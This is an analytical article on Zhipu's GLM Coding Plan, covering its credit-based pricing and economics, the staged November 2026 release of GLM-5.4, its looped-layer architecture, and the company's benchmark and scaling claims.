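DeepSWE gives a reasonable idea of how many tokens a substantial coding job uses. GLM-5.3 took in roughly 9.6 million input tokens and produced about 80,000 output tokens per attempt. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists API prices of $1.40 per million tokens for new input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. At those prices, one job costs $3.94 if 90% of the input comes from the cache. This is close to the $3.99 on the DeepSWE leaderboard, so the 90% assumption is plausible.

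The same job uses 2,323 credits at peak hours and 1,162 at other times. A Lite subscriber can't finish it within one five-hour quota at peak hours, and can finish only one such job per quota at other times. Lite is enough for small repairs, but a few jobs of this size use up the weekly quota.

A developer on the Max tier, which costs $168 a month, might give the model 24 such jobs every working day for four weeks, all outside peak hours. At 35 minutes per job, this would keep two agents busy for seven hours a day.

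| Kind of token | Amount | Cost through the API | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 461 million | $645 | 159,000 |
| Cached input | 4,147 million | $1,078 | 353,000 |
| Output | 38 million | $169 | 46,000 |
| Total | 4,646 million | $1,892 | 558,000 |

The Max tier provides 560,000 credits over four weeks, just enough for this work. The same work would cost 11 times as much through the API, where the output alone would cost as much as the subscription. The plan saves this developer 91%, close to the 92% maximum that Zhipu advertises.

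The saving shrinks for people who work at peak hours or run fewer jobs. If half the jobs ran at peak hours, the credits would cover about 80 jobs a week instead of 120, and the saving on those jobs would be 87%. With fewer than 43 jobs a month, or about two per working day, the API would be cheaper than the Max plan. The calculation also counts every job as useful, but GLM-5.3 failed about three in ten attempts on DeepSWE, and failed attempts use credits too.

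### Computing power and money

Zhipu reported more than 242,000 paying developers on the Coding Plan in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, filed under its former English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Requests through the plan rose more than 23-fold between the start of 2026 and the end of August, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

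Zhipu doesn't report the plan's revenue separately. It appears to include it in its open platform and API business, which took in 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026. If all 242,000 developers had paid the V2 Pro price in China for six months, the plan would have brought in about 216 million yuan. The real figure depends on how many new subscribers joined and how many paid the higher prices abroad, but the plan was probably the smaller part of the business. The business as a whole kept 24.6% of its revenue after the direct costs of the service, up from 18.9% in 2025. That gross profit of around 200 million yuan was less than a tenth of what Zhipu spent on research and development.

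The generous quotas make sense only if most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused. Serving the developer in the example would probably cost Zhipu far more than $168 unless its computing costs are a small fraction of its API prices, and the thin margin suggests that they are not. The quotas have also become less generous. Zhipu valued a full V2 quota at 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at API prices, while the maximum saving of 92% under V3 means a quota worth about 12 times the fee.

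The off-peak discount helps with the same problem. Zhipu needs enough chips for the busiest hours of a Chinese working day, and many of them would otherwise sit idle at night. From 3 September to 7 October, the company also let paying subscribers use GLM-5.3-Flash without limit in ZCode between 23:00 and 09:00. Extra use at those hours costs Zhipu little, as long as it doesn't crowd out API customers.

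Zhipu restricted sales of the plan until it had more chips, then opened it to everyone on 31 July. 吕 (2026) reported in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* that the company had built data centers with a capacity of about one gigawatt, using only Chinese AI chips. Zhipu says its cost of producing a token has fallen 80% since the start of the year. Mo and Baptista, writing for Reuters in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, linked the company's move away from imported chips to tighter American export controls.

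More capacity will be expensive. Zhipu raised about $5 billion in September. *在 AI「囤粮潮」里，拆解智谱 50 亿美元的「技术账本」* (徐, 2026) reported that roughly 60% of the proceeds would go to the next models and computing infrastructure. Analysts cited by Mo and Baptista expect Zhipu to make an adjusted profit by 2028.

### Against Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions

At the start of 2026 the GLM Coding Plan cost a fraction of what its Western rivals charged. By June its cheapest tier, Lite, cost $18 a month, about as much as rival plans. Lushbinary, a software company's blog, listed Claude Pro at $17 to $20 a month and ChatGPT Plus, which includes OpenAI's Codex, at $20.

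Zhipu's remaining advantage is the amount of use its plans allow. It has promoted Lite as offering about three times the usage of Claude Pro, and at launch it claimed that Max offered three times the usage of the largest Claude plan. These advertising claims are hard to check because the companies measure usage differently. More tokens also don't necessarily mean more finished work, since GLM-5.3 used about 40% more output tokens per success than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE.

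Anthropic has faced the same trouble with heavy users. In a July 2025 statement quoted on Willison's blog, it announced weekly limits for Claude Pro and Max, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some people ran Claude Code day and night, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Zhipu's weekly limit is therefore a common way to handle heavy use, though its peak-hour pricing responds more directly to a shortage of chips.

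### Uploaded code, reset cards and a drop in quality

In September developers discovered that ZCode had been uploading code from their projects. On 18 September Zhipu attributed this to part of its code-indexing feature, which could upload a project while generating documentation pages. The feature was initially on by default. Zhipu fixed the fault, published ZCode's source code and brought in outside auditors. Ten days later it announced that it had removed the upload function and deleted the data, and that a third party had confirmed this.

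Zhipu also compensated paying subscribers, and former ones who returned within a month, with four weekly and four five-hour reset cards, according to 可 (2026), in *智谱ZCode再公布新补偿方案*. A reset card refills a used quota immediately and starts a new cycle. A weekly card also refills the five-hour quota, but a five-hour card doesn't affect the weekly one. The cards expired after a month, and the best time to use a weekly card was just after running out. A Pro subscriber who did this four times gained 240,000 credits, equivalent to four more weeks. Subscribers who rarely reached the limit gained almost nothing, although their code was just as likely to have been uploaded.

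In October, some subscribers also complained that the model had become noticeably less capable, which Chinese users call *jiangzhi*, or "dumbing down". Such a decline could come from a change to the model, a fault in the service or shorter reasoning at busy times, and subscribers have little chance of telling which. Zhipu sent the affected users a notice of compensation and promised a further quota reset after its next model came out, as reported in 金融界's *智谱就GLM Coding Plan“降智”发补偿通知，预告新模型发布后再赠额度重置机会* (2026). That model was GLM-5.4, for which most subscribers also received a 50% larger allowance.

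## The release of GLM-5.4, 23 November to 2 December 2026

Zhipu had not released a new flagship for almost a hundred days when news of GLM-5.4 began to spread. On 21 November the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported, in *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), that the model would come out the following week and that a small group of users was already testing a preview. The news portal Sina republished the story on 22 November. GLM-5.3 could read only text. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash accepted images but had started to fall behind, so a stronger model that could read both text and images would fill a gap.

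The site predicted that GLM-5.4 would improve on GLM-5.3 but not match Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It had little evidence beyond comparison videos that users had posted.

### First the menu, then the announcement

GLM-5.4 appeared in the Coding Plan's model menu around midday, Beijing time, on Monday 23 November, before Zhipu had announced it. At 14:31, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reported that subscribers could use the model although its official release was still to come. The menu listed image input and a million-token context window, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). A member of Zhipu's operations team said the company had spent three months scaling up its models and its Loop Transformer, a network that runs a group of its layers more than once per token with the same weights. Zhipu had not published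 a parameter count or benchmark results.

The formal announcement came before 18:00. According to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), Zhipu opened the model to every Coding Plan subscriber at once, promised an API after a safety assessment, and said it planned to publish the weights "responsibly", but gave no date for either. 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026) quotes the announcement's warning that the model slips easily into very long reasoning, a flaw that Zhipu considers partly a strength.

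The announcement still included no test scores for GLM-5.4 itself. Two days later, 송 (2026) pointed out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that Zhipu had published figures only for a 30-billion-parameter model.

### What subscribers got

GLM-5.4 was available on all three tiers, including Lite at $18 a month. Subscribers could give it screenshots as well as text, and choose between low, high and max effort. In most tools they selected it by entering "glm-5.4" as the model name. In Claude Code they had to add "[1m]" to get the full million-token window.

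Subscribers on V2, V3 and team plans could also use GLM-5.4 for 50% more work than GLM-5.3. 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026), a reprint of a story from The Paper, says the increase was for users with a weekly quota. Anyone still on V1, which has no weekly quota, would therefore have received the model but not the increase.

On V2, the increase raises Lite's limit from about 80 prompts to 120 every five hours, and from 400 to 600 a week. On V3, a week's credits could previously cover eight jobs of the size GLM-5.3 handled on DeepSWE, for a Lite subscriber working outside peak hours. The larger allowance raises that to 12 if GLM-5.4 needs the same number of tokens as GLM-5.3.

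It may need more, given its tendency to overthink. But reasoning counts as output, and output makes up only about 8% of the credits in a job of that size. GLM-5.4 would have to produce about seven times as much output as GLM-5.3 to use up the increase through output alone. Short questions, however, have little history to resend, so most of their credits go on output. On these, a model that thinks for twice as long can use a larger share of the subscriber's allowance than before, even though the allowance has grown.

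### Other ways in

Besides the Coding Plan, GLM-5.4 was available from the first day in ZCode and in Z.ai Chat, Zhipu's chatbot. It was also in Trae, WorkBuddy and Qoder, which are coding platforms from other companies. 第一财经's *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao work assistant offered the model to its subscribers before the API opened. Until then, there was no official pay-per-token access, which a company needs to build the model into its own product.

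In *GLM-5.4*, Willison (2026) describes signing up for the Coding Plan because he wanted to call the model from his own program and the regular API did not offer it. He found that the plan and the regular API share an address for requests in one of OpenAI's formats, and that his plan key worked there. Zhipu's terms limit the plan to a list of approved tools, but the company was not technically enforcing that limit, at least at this address.

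### The API opens

Zhipu opened the API on 2 December, nine days after the launch, at the same price as GLM-5.3, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The unchanged price per token is a good deal for users because a looped model needs more computing per token than an ordinary model of the same size.

Other companies began selling access the same day. Volcano Ark, ByteDance's cloud service for AI models, announced its own GLM-5.4 API that afternoon. The French AI company Mistral offered the model on European servers "on day zero", with up to 128,000 output tokens per reply. Mistral's product table lists "750B Active Parameters", which must be the total, since the GLM-5 line has used about 40 billion per token. By the next morning, ModelIndex's price comparison, *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed seven providers, including Zhipu and the American company Prime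 Intellect. According to 赵's *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网* (2026), China's national supercomputing network followed on 3 December and included the model in its own discounted subscription.

Most of these providers matched Zhipu's prices for new input and output. Their prices for cached input, which matter most for a coding agent, varied more. The last column of the table shows what each provider would charge for a job with 9.6 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 80,000 output tokens. These are GLM-5.3's approximate figures on DeepSWE, so GLM-5.4's real costs may differ.

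| Provider | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $3.94 |
| Mistral | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 | $2.91 |
| Baseten | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 | $2.91 |
| Prime Intellect | $1.20 | $0.10 | $4.00 | $2.34 |

Prime Intellect charges only 9% less than Zhipu for output, but the whole job costs 41% less. This saving depends on the provider finding the history in its cache. A provider with a lower price for cached input can cost more if its cache misses more often.

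### Are the weights out?

The weights were not available on 23 November, and by 3 December the evidence of a release was mixed. ModelIndex labeled GLM-5.4 "open weights" and linked to a page for it on Hugging Face, where Zhipu publishes its models. But ModelIndex collects its data automatically from OpenRouter, and some of it is plainly not from Zhipu. It lists the maximum reply length as 943,718 tokens, exactly nine-tenths of the context window, whereas Mistral gives 128,000. Software could have added the label and link in the same way, on the assumption that Zhipu would release the weights as it had for earlier models. News reports on the API opening don't mention a release of the weights, so it is safer to treat them as unreleased until Zhipu announces otherwise. The same applies to the model card, the technical description that Zhipu publishes alongside the weights.

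Copies of the model have almost certainly left Zhipu's computers. Mistral runs GLM-5.4 itself and promises customers that it keeps none of their data, a promise it could hardly keep if it forwarded their requests to Zhipu. If the weights were not public on 2 December, Zhipu must have supplied them privately to at least one company. Supplying them privately is a much smaller step than publishing them, because Zhipu knows who has the model and can restrict its use by contract.

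### The safety explanation

Zhipu says it served subscribers first for safety reasons. The API had to wait for an assessment, and according to the launch post, as quoted by Willison, the weights would follow "after completing necessary safety hardening". Both descriptions are vague. An assessment measures what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it. Hardening suggests changing the model, perhaps by training it to refuse more dangerous requests. If so, the published weights may behave a little differently from the model subscribers have used since November, and test results for one would not automatically apply to the other.

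Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 makes the explanation more believable. Zhipu held back that model's weights in August for two weeks of extra safety evaluation because the model was good at attacking software, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Security partners that Zhipu had vetted took part in the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would make attacks considerably more common or more dangerous.

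Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, on schedule. According to a short, machine-written DoNews item, the license requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others. If that is right, some of the restrictions remained after the two weeks.

GLM-5.4 is supposed to be a stronger coding model than GLM-5.3, so it would be odd if Zhipu had skipped this step. The argument is most convincing for the weights, because Zhipu can't take them back once people have downloaded them, and anyone with enough hardware can train the refusals away.

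The safety explanation is less convincing for the API. Zhipu can monitor an API, block a customer or shut it down entirely, just as it can with the Coding Plan. On 24 November, a person who wanted to misuse GLM-5.4 needed only $18 and a coding tool, which they would probably have wanted to use anyway. The plan's quotas limit how much damage one account can do, and its approved tools give Zhipu a narrower range of uses to watch, but Willison's experience shows that the second safeguard was unreliable. An unfinished safety assessment is a reason to keep a model from everyone or to admit only a few vetted testers, but Zhipu had given GLM-5.4 to all its subscribers, who probably number in the hundreds of thousands.

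Zhipu had also staged earlier releases, going back at least to June. AIX财经's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (2026) gives the release dates of GLM-5.3 and its API.

| Model | Launch | API | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | – | 16 June |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 19 August | 28 August |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | 2 December | Planned, no date given |

A dash means that no date is given. Zhipu also released GLM-5.2 to subscribers first, before GLM-5.3's skill at attacking software raised concerns. Safety may explain why the gaps have grown longer, but Zhipu probably had other reasons for starting with subscribers.

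### Other possible reasons

No source confirms any of the following reasons, and several of them could be true at once.

Scarce computing power is the most plausible reason Zhipu started with the Coding Plan. Zhipu had rationed the plan for half a year because it lacked chips, and 快科技 described a shortage across the Chinese AI industry just before the launch. Quotas cap subscribers' usage, whereas API customers can send as many requests as they are willing to pay for. Starting with the plan would let Zhipu see how much computing the looped model needed in practice before it took on uncapped API demand. Figures from the API's first day fit this explanation. ModelIndex put the uptime of Zhipu's own service at 88.0%, while the other six providers were between 99.1% and 100%. However, these figures cover less than a day, and new services often have early problems unrelated to capacity.

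The larger allowance is the main evidence against a severe chip shortage. Zhipu would probably not have given most of its subscribers 50% more use of its most demanding model if it had been desperately short of chips. It may have had enough chips for a predictable load but not for an unpredictable one, or it may have expected most subscribers not to use the extra allowance.

The delay could also have sold subscriptions. Willison bought one for this reason, and Zhipu gives no refunds. The company needs money, having lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). But subscriptions are a poor way to make money from heavy users, because a full quota was already worth about 12 times the fee at API prices under V3, and is worth about 18 times with the increase. The delay also didn't cost Zhipu much in API sales, since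 customers could keep using GLM-5.3 at the same price. It probably had little effect on revenue either way.

Zhipu may have wanted feedback as well. The company tends to let users try models before it says much about them. It put GLM-5 on OpenRouter under the name Pony Alpha and GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha. It knew from the start that GLM-5.4 tended to overthink, and programmers working on real projects would quickly show how often this happened and whether the result was worth the wait. Early access and a bigger allowance would also have been a sensible way to keep subscribers after the uploaded code and the complaints about declining quality in the autumn.

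Some of the nine days may also have been spent preparing to launch on several clouds at once. Each provider, including Mistral and ByteDance, would have had to install a very large model with an unfamiliar architecture, check that it gave the right answers and set up billing.

### Nine days without standard tests

Between 23 November and 2 December, independent testers had no official API for GLM-5.4, so they could not run standard benchmarks on it. The first assessments came from Zhipu, the people it had chosen to test the preview, and subscribers trying the model on their own tasks. According to 东方财富网, for example, preview users had rated it above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters.

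A tester could have used the same route as Willison but would soon have reached the quota. If GLM-5.4 used as many tokens as GLM-5.3, one attempt at each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks would take about 131,000 credits outside peak hours. That would fit within the Max plan's weekly quota, which the increase had raised to about 210,000 credits. The leaderboard uses four attempts per task, which would take about 525,000 credits. A single Max subscription could have provided at most two weekly quotas in the nine days, leaving the tester about 100,000 credits short.

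Two subscriptions, costing $336 in total, would have been enough for benchmarking. But connecting a benchmark's own harness would probably have broken the plan's terms, and Zhipu can freeze accounts for that. Testing firms that publish their methods had good reason not to try, so independent benchmarking did not start in earnest until 2 December.

### GLM-5.5

Before GLM-5.4 came out, the Chinese press had been waiting for GLM-5.5. In October, purported notes from a discussion with an expert on Zhipu circulated online. According to the notes, as reported in 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026), GLM-5.5 would appear in late October or early November with 2.5 to 3.5 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in earlier rumors. The notes also described revenue-sharing talks with several cloud companies, so that customers everywhere could use the model from the first day. 快科技 cautioned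 that it could not fully confirm these claims, and at least the release date was wrong.

Later reports changed the expected release date to December. 吕 wrote on 23 November that Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base model. 东方财富网 reported that management expected to launch a model of this size in the fourth quarter, and attributed the December date to the market. In its own announcement on 23 November, Zhipu said only that its next model would be significantly larger and would arrive soon.

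There was no sign of a GLM-5.5 release by 4 December, when 赵 still called GLM-5.4 Zhipu's flagship. If GLM-5.5 arrives before the end of the year, GLM-5.4 will have been the flagship for less than six weeks.

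## What Zhipu changed in GLM-5.4 and the coding gains it reports

Unlike GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 can read images and runs more than a third of its layers twice for every token. Zhipu's launch post, *GLM-5.4: Toward Generalized Coding with Our First Loop Transformer*, is mostly about the repeated layers. It explains the design in some detail but gives little evidence of better coding. The only controlled experiment used a much smaller model and included no coding test. Zhipu's only result for GLM-5.4 itself is a chart of wins and losses against GLM-5.3.

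### A second run through the middle layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers using information from earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. According to Raschka, GLM-5.2 has 78 layers and uses 6,144 numbers for each token's hidden state.

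The number of layers limits how much reasoning a model can do per token, because each layer can build only on the work of earlier layers. To complete a line of code that calls a function, for example, a model may have to recognize that the program imported the function under another name, find the original definition and work out what kind of value it returns. Each step depends on the previous one. Reasoning models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps as text. Extra layers also help, but at GLM-5's size each one adds nearly 10 billion parameters that the operator has to keep in memory.

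A Loop Transformer runs some of its existing layers again instead. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, describes the order shown in Zhipu's diagram. Layers 1 to 26 run once. Layers 27 to 54 run, and then run again on their own output with the same weights. Layers 55 to 78 run once, and the model makes its prediction. In total, each token goes through

26 + (28 × 2) + 24 = 106 layer runs,

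or 36% more than the 78 of an ordinary pass. The model still has about 750 billion parameters. But if each layer does about the same amount of work, the computing per token is now closer to that of a model with 54 billion active parameters than one with 40 billion.

Zhipu justifies the design by arguing that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge. This is plausible for debugging, where the relevant facts are usually in the project's own files, but less so for a task that depends on knowing an obscure library.

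### Making the second pass work

Simply running the layers twice caused trouble. When the second pass overwrote the hidden state, the numbers in it grew from one pass to the next, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had seen in training. Zhipu therefore added a gate, which sets how much of each pass's update the model keeps. In simplified form, the new hidden state is

*h* + *g* × *u*,

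where *h* is the state before the pass, *u* is the update that the layers propose and *g* is the gate. If *g* is close to 0, the pass changes little, and if it is close to 1, the model keeps the whole update. The gate has a separate value for each token and each pass.

After training, Zhipu found that the gate let through only a small part of the first update and all of the second. On difficult tokens, it let through more of the first update. 钛媒体's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考* compares this to drafting and revising, with the first pass sketching the overall structure and the second refining it. A simpler explanation is also possible. The original model made one full update in these layers, so the gate may follow this pattern because a small change followed by a full one keeps the hidden state close to what the later layers were trained on.

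Memory was another problem. At every layer, a model stores a record of each earlier token so that it does not have to process the whole history again. These records make up the key-value cache, which allows providers to charge less for repeated input. A simple loop would keep a second set of records for the 28 repeated layers, making the whole cache 36% larger. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reads the first pass's records and keeps its own only for the latest 128 tokens. With a million tokens of history, GLM-5.4 stores 3,584 extra records, one per token per layer, instead of the 28 million that a simple loop would store.

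The drawback of this saving is that during the second pass, a token can use second-pass results only for the last 128 tokens, perhaps a dozen lines of code. For earlier tokens, it has to use the less refined first-pass results. The harm is probably limited, because layers 55 to 78 keep full records based on the second pass's output. There is also a precedent in Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance. Raschka notes that keeping only the last pass's cache while Ouro generated text cut memory use to a quarter, with little loss in performance.

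GLM-5.2 already let groups of four layers share one sparse-attention selection of earlier tokens. GLM-5.4 saves some more computation by also reusing the first pass's selections in the second pass. Zhipu reports that this works almost as well as selecting again.

### When Zhipu added the loop

News reports describe GLM-5.4 as built on GLM-5, converted from it or trained further from it, so it is somewhat unclear when the loop was added. The most detailed accounts agree that Zhipu converted the GLM-5 base model into a looped model through continued training, after the base model's initial training. Maier gives this sequence from the launch post, and Faisal (2026), in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model*, also reports that Zhipu continued from the old base instead of building a new one.

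Zhipu most likely began training GLM-5.4 without a loop, continued training with one, and then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning. A caption in the launch post, reproduced in *实测GLM-5.4* (李, 2026), mentions supervised fine-tuning on texts of up to 200,000 tokens. This could suggest that the loop was added during fine-tuning, but the caption describes the smaller experimental models as they were when Zhipu tested them.

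Zhipu converted an existing model because, it says, looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. A loop increases the computing needed for each training token, so the same budget would cover about 26% fewer tokens with GLM-5.4's loop. A late conversion avoids most of that extra computing.

GLM-5.3 differed from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, but GLM-5.4 adds a loop, more training on the base model, image input and presumably new post-training. Even a large improvement over GLM-5.3 would therefore not show how much the loop contributed.

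### Earlier looped models

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which reused its layers and could stop early on easy tokens. Interest returned with Ouro in October 2025, and several looped models followed in 2026. LoopCoder, a programming model, is the closest to GLM-5.4 in method. Its developers also folded the layers of an ordinary trained model into a loop and trained it further. They reported that LoopCoder performed about as well as ordinary models with more parameters.

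Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, three days before GLM-5.4. In the announcement, quoted by Willison, the company says the loop helps the model reach correct answers with fewer tokens, especially in agentic coding. The table gives Raschka's layer counts for five looped models.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers in the loop | Passes | Layer runs per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
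| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 | 300% |
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 | 100% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 12 | 3 | 48 | 100% |
| Dory1.0 4B | 36 | 20 | 2 | 56 | 56% |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 28 | 2 | 106 | 36% |

GLM-5.4 has by far the most parameters of the four models whose size is known, but the smallest relative increase in depth of all five. Two passes may be a sensible limit, since Nanbeige's developers tried more passes and found that they slowed training and added little. 钛媒体 describes GLM-5.4 as the first demonstration that the approach is feasible at 750 billion parameters. It is feasible in the sense that the model runs and customers use it, but that doesn't show whether the loop makes a model of this size much better.

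### The 30-billion-parameter experiment

Zhipu tested the loop on a model with 30 billion parameters and the same architecture as the large one. It trained one version with the loop and one without. Both had the same number of parameters and could reason before answering, but the looped version used about 10% more computing in total. The looped version scored higher on all five tests that Zhipu reported. The last column of the table shows how many fewer errors it made, as a share of the ordinary version's errors.

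| Test | What it covers | Ordinary | Looped | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 | 14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 | 17% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 | 12% |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many academic subjects | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 | 12% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 | 7% |

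None of the five tests measures coding. 钛媒体 concludes from the results that the loop helps most with long chains of reasoning, and lists code among the areas that benefit most, but it gives no coding score. AA-LCR is the closest to a coding agent's work, since an agent also has to find and combine facts in a long history.

The pattern 钛媒体 describes is also weaker than the gains in points suggest. The loop raised the AIME25 score by more than three times as many points as the MMLU-Pro score, but the ordinary version already answered most MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so it had less room to improve. The loop removed a similar share of the errors on both tests. IFBench, which involves the least reasoning, still has the smallest gain on either measure.

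The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. All five results point in the same direction, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so even its 3.4-point gain is hard to attribute to luck. But AIME25 has only 30 problems, so its gain amounts to between three and four problems, and another set could give quite a different figure.

The extra training is a more serious concern. The ordinary version might also have improved with 10% more training, though probably not this much, since 10% is a small change in a training budget. If both versions saw the same text and the small model looped the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, the extra 10% would be the computing needed to run the loop for a bit more than a quarter of the training. Maier considers the experiment sensible but makes the same criticism about unequal computing.

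#### Shorter answers

The looped version also generated less text. Maier reports a reduction of 2% to about 15%, depending on the test, 钛媒体 reports 10% to 14%, and 李 reports 11.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Most of the reduction came from shorter reasoning, and Zhipu thinks some of the reasoning moved from the written text into the second pass. That would fit what Thinking Machines Lab says about Inkling 2 Mini, but the extra training could also have made the model more concise.

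Shorter answers only partly offset the loop's extra computation. With 36% more layer runs per token and 10% to 14% fewer tokens, the large model would still do 17% to 22% more work per answer. Customers pay by the token, so they would benefit while Zhipu bore the extra cost. The benefit for coding agents would be tiny, because output uses so few of the credits in a long job that making it 12% shorter would save about 1% of them.

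#### From 30 billion parameters to 750 billion

The experiment is good evidence that this kind of loop can improve a model. The two versions had the same number of parameters, so comparing them isolates the loop's effect much better than comparing GLM-5.4 with a competitor would. The experiment does not measure how much the loop improves GLM-5.4, for several reasons besides the difference in size.

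The small models were weak, since an AIME25 score of 19% is far below what leading models achieved even in 2025. A technique that helps a weak model solve moderately hard problems may do less for a model that can already solve them. The caption also suggests that the small models had received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason at length and correct itself. GLM-5.3 had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so its written reasoning may already provide some of the benefit of a second pass.

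According to Maier, Zhipu says it also validated the loop at 1 billion, 4 billion and 750 billion parameters, but it published figures only for 30 billion. If the gain held steady or grew between 1 billion and 30 billion, the case for a benefit at 750 billion would be much stronger, but a shrinking gain would weaken it. Zhipu could also compare GLM-5.4 with an equivalently trained version that skips the second pass, though that would be expensive.

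### Wins and losses against GLM-5.3

In its developer documentation, Zhipu reports that GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of comparisons with GLM-5.3, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Zhipu doesn't list the tasks, give the number of comparisons or explain how they were judged. On 27 November, Maier knew of no other result for the flagship, and no benchmark table from Zhipu had appeared by 4 December, two days after the API opened.

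Counting a tie as half a win, GLM-5.4 scored 0.511 + 0.257/2, or about 0.64. The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, converts a score *s* into a rating difference:

400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

A score of 0.64 corresponds to a difference of 100 points, which would be a clear but not overwhelming advantage. Leaving out ties raises GLM-5.4's share of wins to 69% and the difference to 138 points, so even the treatment of ties affects the result.

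With 100 comparisons, the 95% range for GLM-5.4's lead would be about 40 to 165 points. With 1,000, it would be about 80 to 120. GLM-5.4 would be ahead in both cases, so the unreported sample size matters less than the unreported tasks and judging method.

In each comparison, people or a language model probably judged which of two finished answers, such as two web pages, was better. A preference for one page over another can reflect its colors or layout even if both pages work. If each comparison had instead been a coding task with a pass or fail result, GLM-5.4 would have won when it passed and GLM-5.3 failed. GLM-5.3 would then have failed at least 51% of the tasks, although it failed only 31% of attempts on DeepSWE. GLM-5.4's pass rate would also have been 28 points higher than GLM-5.3's, the difference between its wins and losses. That would be a larger gain than GLM-5.3 made over GLM-5.2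 on either DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench 3.0.

The choice of tasks could also have favored the new model. If a tenth of them included a picture, GLM-5.3 would have lost those regardless of its programming ability. Without those tasks, GLM-5.4's score would be 0.60 and its advantage about 70 points. There is no evidence that Zhipu included such tasks, but the chart does not rule it out.

It is also unclear how much reasoning time each model was given. A model that wins half of its comparisons but takes several times as long may be a worse choice for everyday programming. GLM-5.3 also gave the better answer in nearly a quarter of Zhipu's own comparisons, so subscribers have some reason to keep both models available.

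### The claim to match much larger models

Zhipu says that GLM-5.4 reaches "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models", which are about 2.7 to 4 times its size. 罗 reports the same claim from the company's Chinese announcement. If the claim is true, GLM-5.4 matches models that need up to about four times as much memory for their weights. This would matter particularly to a Chinese company with limited access to chips.

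The claim is hard to test because a model's capability depends on its data, training methods and the number of parameters used per token, as well as its total number of parameters. In the weakest sense, the claim means that GLM-5.4 performs as well as some existing model of that size. That could be true without a loop, since GLM-5.3 has none and still tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index in August. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, would be a more relevant comparison, but a tie with it still wouldn't separate the loop's effect from those of other differences between the two companies' methods.

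It is doubtful that the loop is equivalent in a stricter sense, giving Zhipu the same improvement as enlarging its own model to 2 or 3 trillion parameters. An ordinary model with 106 separate layers of the same kind would have about 1 trillion parameters. Running 28 layers twice should normally help less than adding 28 new layers, because new layers could learn to do something different. On this reasoning, the loop makes GLM-5.4 comparable to an ordinary model of at most about 1 trillion parameters.

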